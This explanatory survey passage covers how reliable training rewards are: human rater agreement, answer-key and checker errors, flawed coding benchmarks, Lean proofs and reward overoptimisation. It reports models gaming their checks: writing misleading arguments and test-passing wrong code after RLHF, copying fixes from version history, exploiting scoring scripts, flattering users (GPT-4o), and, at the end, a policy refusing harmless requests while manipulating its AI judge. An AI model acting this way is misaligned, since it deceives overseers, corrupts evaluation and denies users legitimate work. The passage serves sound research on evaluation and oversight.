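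Published datasets often report much higher agreement because their makers calculate it after removing disagreements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is unusual in reporting agreement both before and after this filtering. Raters scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the raw kappa was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped pairs where those three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same filter on a larger dataset, with over 6,400 raters and specialists for science, code and languages other than English, and reports a kappa of 0.890.

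Suppose five raters score a pair of replies −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 3, which span only two points, and records that the second reply is better. The final label doesn't reflect the two raters who preferred the first reply. Raters who scored at random would also seem to agree after this filtering, so the 0.890 is weak evidence of how well people agreed before it.

A sound way to check raters' judgements is to withhold one rater's verdict and test whether the others predict it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) did this for HelpSteer3. The withheld rater agreed with the others only 3.65 percentage points more often when they expressed strong preferences than when they expressed weak ones. The paper rightly disregards the 100% agreement it found between the combined label and the verdicts used to produce it.

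Raters can also agree with each other while judging something other than what the designer wants. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences in Adroit, a set of robot-control tasks, with the tasks' programmed reward. The people contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons on one dataset and 55% on another, whereas random choices would have contradicted it in about half. The paper calls this noise, but raters who do worse than chance may well be following their own standard, such as how smooth the movement looks.

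### Known answers, repeated items and experts

The simplest check on a rater is to hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones. On 20 such items with two possible verdicts, someone who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time reaches that score about 99% of the time. A pass mark of 15 therefore separates careless raters from good ones, but a mediocre rater who is right 75% of the time still passes more often than not. Hidden items also need a clear answer, which rules out most questions of taste. Easy items won't reveal whether a rater misses subtle errors.

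Raters' judgements also drift over months of work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends catching this with periodic audits and calibration tasks, in which raters judge a common set of examples.

Repeated items can reveal unreliable ratings even when there is no correct answer to compare them with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. Among 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings on differently worded versions of the same request were more than 30 points apart, although this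 figure is based on only three pairs of requests. One person rated a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, such inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and age, politics and personality hardly predict them. A developer therefore can't screen for consistent raters in advance and has to repeat some items during the work.

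The most direct way to check whether raters lacked the knowledge to judge answers is to have experts re-grade a random sample blind, as in an audit of an AI judge. This costs more, and experts have limits too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, two experienced annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, checked whether revised answers had fixed a known fault. They set aside 16 of 110 cases as outside their knowledge. The researchers also gave up on using human labels to compare two long answers as wholes because the task was too hard. The experts could check a specific fault, but they couldn't rule out that the revision had introduced another.

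### Estimating error rates from agreement

When several people rate the same items, the pattern of agreement shows who disagrees with the rest. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement dropped after a new annotator joined. Pairwise comparisons showed that the drop came from that person, whose chance-corrected agreement with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11.

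In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene developed a statistical method to estimate the error rates of doctors assessing patients when the correct answers are unknown. The method starts from a guess at the answers and counts each doctor's errors against it. It then uses the resulting error rates to work out which answers are probably correct, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each accept or reject the same 1,000 answers:

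| Who disagrees | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 490 |
| Cal, against Ann and Ben | 330 |
| Ben, against Ann and Cal | 90 |
| Ann, against Ben and Cal | 90 |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that the majority accepts half the answers in each row and rejects the other half. Each rater's false-positive and false-negative rates are then equal, so one error rate per person is enough.

The starting guess is that the majority is always right. On that assumption Cal errs on 33% of the answers, and Ann and Ben on 9% each. These rates show how far to trust each majority. When Ann and Ben outvote Cal, the probability that they are right is

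(0.91 × 0.91 × 0.33) / (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.33 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.67) ≈ 0.98

When Ann and Cal outvote Ben, it is

(0.91 × 0.09 × 0.67) / (0.91 × 0.09 × 0.67 + 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.33) = 0.67

When Ann and Ben disagree, their verdicts cancel out because the two are equally reliable, so only Cal's verdict counts. A unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.995.

The next step recounts the errors using these probabilities. Cal is probably wrong on 98% of the 330 answers where he stands alone, on 33% of the 180 where he sides with one colleague against the other, and on 0.5% of the unanimous ones:

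330 × 0.98 + 180 × 0.33 + 490 × 0.005 ≈ 385

Cal's estimated error rate rises from 33% to about 38.5%, and Ann's and Ben's rise to 9.9%. After further rounds, the estimates settle at 40% for Cal and 10% for the other two. Cal's Youden's J is only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for Ann and Ben. In this example the method picks the same verdicts as a majority vote, but it also shows that the 180 verdicts in which Cal had the deciding vote have only a 60% chance of being right, which makes them the ones to send to an expert.

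The method assumes that, among items with the same correct answer, one rater's mistakes are unrelated to another's. If Cal were always right and Ann and Ben had both been fooled by the same 330 answers, the table would be the same, and Dawid and Skene's calculation would still give Cal the 40% error rate. Persuasive text causes this kind of shared mistake, and only labels from outside the group can reveal it. A few dozen hidden items with known answers would be enough to tell whether Cal is right 60% or 100% of the time.

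The calculation also assumes that each answer is either correct or wrong. If Cal just likes shorter replies than the other two do, it still gives him 40%.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

To tell a mistake from a real disagreement, a developer can ask each rater for a reason and check it. If a rater says that a reply gives the wrong date, an expert can look up the date, but no one can look up whether a reply is too long. Asking again some weeks later also helps, because a real preference should not have changed.

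Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in both datasets by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and formatting contributed to 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of cases, the request was vague and each reply answered a reasonable reading of it. Factual errors and similar faults in the replies contributed to only 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6), so the exact shares are uncertain, but most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what people like.

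Raters can be consistent while answering a different question from the one intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will pass every test of self-consistency. The remedy is to find out how raters understood the instructions and rewrite the instructions accordingly. Averaging the two sets of scores would not give a clear measure of either quality.

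They also examined the 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given the same exchange clearly different scores. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to the rater making up an opinion on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. In four cases, the rater seemed confused about the task. The scores for the role-model question still carry some information about what the rater values, whereas those for the greeting can be discarded without losing any.

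Most dataset builders discard or average away disagreement between raters without investigating its cause. HelpSteer2-Preference dropped a tenth of its pairs because the scores were too far apart, then 22% of the remainder because the scores averaged close to zero. A reward model trained on combined verdicts learns little about where people differ. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. It scored the two replies in a pair 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favour one group's taste almost as strongly as if everyone shared it.

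*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that disagreements between raters express the variety of human values, and calls for published datasets to include each rater's verdict. Zhang and colleagues used individual verdicts to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. It was better than standard reward models at distinguishing cases where raters disagreed from cases where they agreed, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

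Removing unreliable raters can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters had given requests harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model. A developer who applied it could be removing the more lenient raters along with the careless ones.

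### Training that makes errors harder to see

All these checks treat a rater's error rate as fixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training the model can raise it. The experiments used two small models from 2023. Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Deepseek-Coder 7B wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a coding benchmark.

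For the questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 with one of two reward models. One was built from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other was a general model built from votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The trusted labels came from people who worked without a time limit.

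| Task and reward | Human accuracy, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct outputs barely changed, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The raters didn't appear to be making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained Llama 2 invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained Deepseek-Coder wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater would think of, even when they failed many of the benchmark's tests.

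Even before training, the readers were right only 57% to 59% of the time when choosing between two answers. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of people who can't check an answer and have to judge it by how it sounds.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found what they consider major bugs, which cast doubt on how ordinary the training was. The reward models for the question-answering task weren't given the passage, so they could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy, Llama 2, was given only the opening of each passage, which they estimate was too little to settle the answer in more than 85% of cases. The policy therefore usually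 couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, so it could only learn to persuade.

They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back towards chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The change of model or prompt must therefore have mattered as well as the missing text. Wen and colleagues replied that hiding the passage imitates the conditions of real raters, who don't have time to read it.

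Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, so the measured drop in human accuracy still holds for those models. Their work does undermine the claim that standard RLHF produces such models by default. Even so, raters' error rates, like an AI judge's, have to be measured on the current policy's outputs, by experts with enough time or by people with help, such as from an AI critic.

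### Feedback from users

Users are the largest and least controlled group of raters. They choose what to rate, rarely check the answer, and follow no instructions. But they know what they wanted and often find out whether the answer worked.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to "short-term feedback". OpenAI published no experiment that removes only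 the thumbs data, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

The checks before release failed. Scores on OpenAI's test sets looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the user trial's results. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too, and the testers' vague unease was the only check without this fault.

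*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* argues that discarding what users say would also be a mistake. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions and write the complaint a user might make about each one. The same model then revised each answer with or without the complaint. It fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the figures were 89% and 70%. Most of the benefit came from complaints that said what the problem was. In a smaller test, a complaint that said only that the answer was wrong, which is close to a thumbs-down, raised the rate from 86.3% to 89.7%.

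AI judges often missed these improvements. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare pairs of revisions in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed version in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations, with ties counted as misses. Revisions made without feedback tended to change the style more and the content less, and the judge seems to have favoured them for that reason.

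The result for real conversations is much weaker than the one for planted errors. Another AI judge counted a revision as a success if it addressed the user's complaint, so a revision that gave in to a mistaken user would also count, which is similar to what went wrong with GPT-4o. Human annotators also agreed poorly with that judge on the real examples (kappa 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). The researchers didn't train a model on the feedback, so we don't yet know whether it would improve a policy.

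Still, unlike a thumbs-up, a written complaint makes a specific claim about a fault, which an expert or a program can test before it affects training. But the complaint may apply only to the user who made it. The study's filter classified fewer than half of the real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. It excluded cases such as someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Negative ratings are therefore a good way to choose which outputs an expert should examine, even where they are too unreliable to serve as the reward.

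## Checking answer keys and test suites

A checker gives the same output the same verdict every time, which human raters do not always do. It therefore also repeats its mistakes, whether they come from the answer key, the software or the policy's access to the scoring.

### Wrong reference answers

If the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer to that question and rewards any answer that makes the same mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an example from ProverBench, a set of mathematics problems for AI provers. The problem concerns the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, and its source gives them as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 1, y = 4 is a solution with u = 2, so the left side is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The source swapped x and u. The left side should be u + x√3, which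 equals 2 + √3 for this solution.

Such errors are common even in well-known datasets. Gupta and Joshi put the share of wrong references at 11% for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and about 20% for PRM800K, a set of human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. They also cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of sampled database-query questions. In that study, researchers tried to build a deliberately wrong answer key from model answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers turned out to be right.

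The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong reference answers is to check them again. This needs experts, but it can change conclusions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query questions in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of the methods being tested. It also cites HLE-Verified, which re-examined a difficult exam for AI models and sorted the questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A developer who sorted training data the same way could leave out the uncertain questions instead of guessing their answers.

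### Extracting the final answer

A reasoning model may write several pages before it reaches an answer, and the checker has to find that answer in the text. Developers usually ask the model to put its answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box. The checker reads only what is in the box, so a correct answer outside it earns no reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing only the extraction method can shift a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

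Policies learn to put their answers in the box, so these false negatives become rarer as training goes on. While they are learning, part of any rise in reward may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

### Comparing two forms of an answer

An answer key gives the right answer in only one form. If the key has "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5", a program that compares them as text rejects a correct answer. Programmers add rules for fractions, brackets and units, but a correct answer in any form they didn't foresee still produces a false negative. False positives are rare because wrong answers seldom match the key.

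Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often three widely used checkers accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. They collected a reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label each answer as correct or incorrect, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with those of two people (κ = 0.93). More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers. A typical checker can't recognise that 3 hours equals 180 minutes, or that 0.5π equals 90°. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

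In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejections. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two AI models then re-examined these and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The false-negative rate must be much lower than 38.5%, which is a share of the rejected answers only, since the 87,000 make up less than 9% of all the answers. In the largest group of wrongly rejected answers, the key or the answer contained words as well as symbols. The next largest group involved formatting, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

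A developer can find many of these errors without trusted labels. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. If a checker rejects a rewritten answer, that is a proven false negative. Xin tested four checkers, scoring each one only on the answer formats it claims to handle.

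| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | No verdict at all (every failure) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

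The last two rows are the same software with different settings, and their results differed on half of the pairs. A developer who says only that a policy was trained on Math-Verify therefore leaves out an important detail, the settings used.

Xin concludes that most of the failures come from simple text handling, not difficult mathematical notation. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because about half of the rewritten answers tested spaces and punctuation. Under Math-Verify's default setting, rewritten sets and intervals failed just as often (37.5%, against 37.2% for spaces and punctuation), but there were far fewer of them. A policy's answers will have a different mix of these types. Still, stripping stray spaces and full stops takes almost no effort. Nobody knows yet how much it would improve a policy, since Xin didn't train one.

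The same method finds false positives if the rewriting changes the meaning. Xin added one to numerical answers, and three of the checkers rejected every altered answer. The checker that compares numerically accepted 16% of them. It allows a difference of 0.01% from the key, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every altered answer where the key was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove this error.

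### A second look at rejected answers

Since rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, a developer can keep their acceptances and have a small model recheck only the rejections. The recheck can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers the false-negative rate and raises the false-positive rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the checker rejects 56 of these along with all 600 wrong ones. Its false-negative rate is 14% and its J is 0.86. If the small model then accepts 28 of the 56 correct answers and 12 of the 600 wrong ones, the false-negative rate falls to 7%, the false-positive rate rises to 2%, and J rises to 0.91. If it instead accepts 42 of the wrong answers, or 7%, J is back at 0.86, and accepting any more would make J lower than it was without the recheck.

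Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck rejected answers. It takes the question, the key and the rejected answer and outputs "True" or "False". They trained two policies with GRPO, each once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. Adding TinyV raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other, and increased training compute by about 6%.

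Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The two policies improved by 10.0 and 6.4 points on that benchmark, but by an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three. The true gain on those three could be larger, because Prime Verifier graded them and may have rejected correct answers from the better policy. Gupta and Joshi point out that the TinyV study doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, which is needed to calculate the J of the combined system.

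Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with no special training, to recheck answers. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. Their method probably adds more training time than TinyV because their model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, while TinyV gives the verdict at once. However, any model that rechecks answers is an AI judge, and the model being trained can learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts.

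### Tests that miss faults

Test suites tend to err in the opposite direction, by accepting faulty programs (false positives). A suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so it misses any fault that those inputs don't expose. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

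Adding tests doesn't by itself make a suite reliable. For MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. When the researchers inspected these programs, only about half were wrong. The extended suite had rejected the others by mistake, so an auditor who treated its verdicts as correct would have estimated the original suite's false-positive rate at roughly twice its true value.

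An attacker can find holes in test suites that ordinary programs don't reveal. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) studied tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model repairs a fault in a real software project. According to Gupta and Joshi's account, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks at the first attempt and on 28.5% after repeated attempts. On R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training, it succeeded on at least 25%. These figures measure the share of tasks on which a passing wrong repair exists, not how often a policy would produce one. In one training experiment, loose tests barely changed the policy's accuracy.

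Adding tests that catch the wrong programs can repair a test suite cheaply. Rajan's automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks for $3.60 in total. But the new tests may themselves be wrong. Of the repair tests that a language model wrote, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the project's own correct fix. Each new test therefore has to accept the reference solution and reject the known wrong one before it is used.

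Developers can also save effort by repairing the worst test suites first. In the MBPP study, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where loose tests would reward wrong code, and fixing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

### The SWE-bench audits

Tests can also be too strict. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report and the code change that fixed it, and the tests come from the same change. The project's programmers wrote them to check their own fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work. OpenAI tried to address this problem when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500.

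OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand a particular implementation. One task asks for a program to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A working solution that calls the function something else fails.
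- In 18.8%, the tests check for features the description doesn't mention. One describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound. Nearly all the faults are false negatives because the tasks checked were ones that o3 had failed. A test that accepts wrong repairs makes a task easier to pass, so o3 would rarely fail such a task. Rajan's attacker found tests that accept wrong repairs in the same benchmark, so SWE-bench Verified has both kinds of error.

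Models sometimes pass these faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Using such a test as a reward would reinforce remembering or guessing a name.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their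 own view before seeing the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The agents were worst at noticing tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The 445 tasks that the filter passed may include more such tests, since neither the agents nor the engineers examined those tasks. An informal audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, which is lower but leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

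Models can pass broken tasks, so a score can exceed the share of tasks that are sound. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it passed at least a third of those, whether through loose tests, lucky guesses or memory.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, can't detect a mistake in translating an ordinary mathematical problem into a formal statement. A language model often does the translating, and Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. Lean defines 2 / 0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

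Some mistakes make a statement too easy. An early version of one CombiBench problem contained contradictory conditions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish the proof without doing the mathematics. An AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 from those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than the one he intended. Other mistakes make a statement impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. An impossible statement only wastes effort in training, because every attempt gets a reward of zero, but a statement that is too easy can lead to a model being rewarded for proving the wrong thing.

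The 4,833 findings from their audit of five benchmarks show where to look for errors more than how common errors are. Only 398 findings come with a formal proof that something is wrong. The rest are warnings about risky patterns, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. Half of the 398 concern a single fault, ProverBench's use of axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a prover can cite. The audit also counts several versions of the same benchmark separately.

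Programs that look for risky patterns can't find a missing condition, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare each formal statement with the original problem. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. The model can therefore help choose which statements an expert should read, but its warnings are too unreliable to accept without that review.

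*Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write software and prove it correct, also uses the agents to find faults in its tasks. An agent may submit a formal proof of a fault instead of a solution, showing that no program can meet the specification, that the requirements contradict one another, or that the reference program breaks them. Its designers used these proofs to repair the benchmark. The approach doesn't work for a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behaviour.

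The software around the kernel needs checking too. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 let one command report success without a finished proof, and at least three of the proofs claimed for the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model relied on it. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which adds the unproved statement to the facts a prover can cite. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which records the statement without letting a prover cite it.

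### Access to the answer and the scoring

A correct test still gives unreliable results if the policy can read the answer or change the score. Coding tasks are especially vulnerable because the policy can open and edit files in a copy of a real project. The project's version history may contain the fix that the task asks for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from that history.

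Auditors usually instruct an agent to cheat and record which tasks it can pass that way. Rajan cites an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks that found 323 an agent could pass by cheating. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models exploited the scoring scripts of one benchmark for tool-using agents in 0% to 22.3% of cases. They also report that stricter scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success, so preventing cheating need not make the tasks harder for models that don't cheat.

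*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments during one large training run. Its developers had audited the environments before the run, but the policy kept finding faults as it became more capable. Several of the faults came from public datasets that other developers also use. SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, SWE-Gym left the correct repair in the project's history, and another environment stored reference solutions where the policy could open them. Some tasks in R2E-Gym had no description.

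## How models learn to exploit AI judges

A policy can exploit an AI judge without access to any files, because the judge reads whatever the policy writes. The exploit can also arise without anyone designing it. Some outputs happen to have a feature the judge overrates, so they earn more reward, and training makes the feature more common. Early in training, the judge's score and the outputs' true quality usually rise together, since the policy has plenty of ordinary faults to correct. Later, the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls.

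### Overoptimisation

Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled the data for training other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then trained a policy on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to grade the result.

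They compared the gold score with how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour outputs that used to be unlikely. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows the formula

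R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors hold it back as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. With made-up values of α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 2.2 when d is about 7.4 and is back to zero when d is about 20. The proxy's score does not show when the policy has passed the peak.

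Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from that model, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but didn't measurably improve its gold score. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance as a smaller one's.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Removing one known bias still leaves a policy able to exploit others. When they corrected for length, which policies commonly exploit, quality still fell later in training, and the correction may have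 made the fall worse.

The formula is better at describing a completed training run than at predicting a future one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many labels it would take to delay the peak. Their design also assumes that the gold model's scores are correct, which is safe only if the policy can't learn to exploit the gold model too.

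### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with language models as judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first, and most of those had learned to do so from the gold judge's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small policies, and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

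Most policies trained on judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest judge.

With judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to get high scores without doing what users asked. In the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected, it consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as the right response. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about this kind of manipulation, and adding more warnings didn't help.

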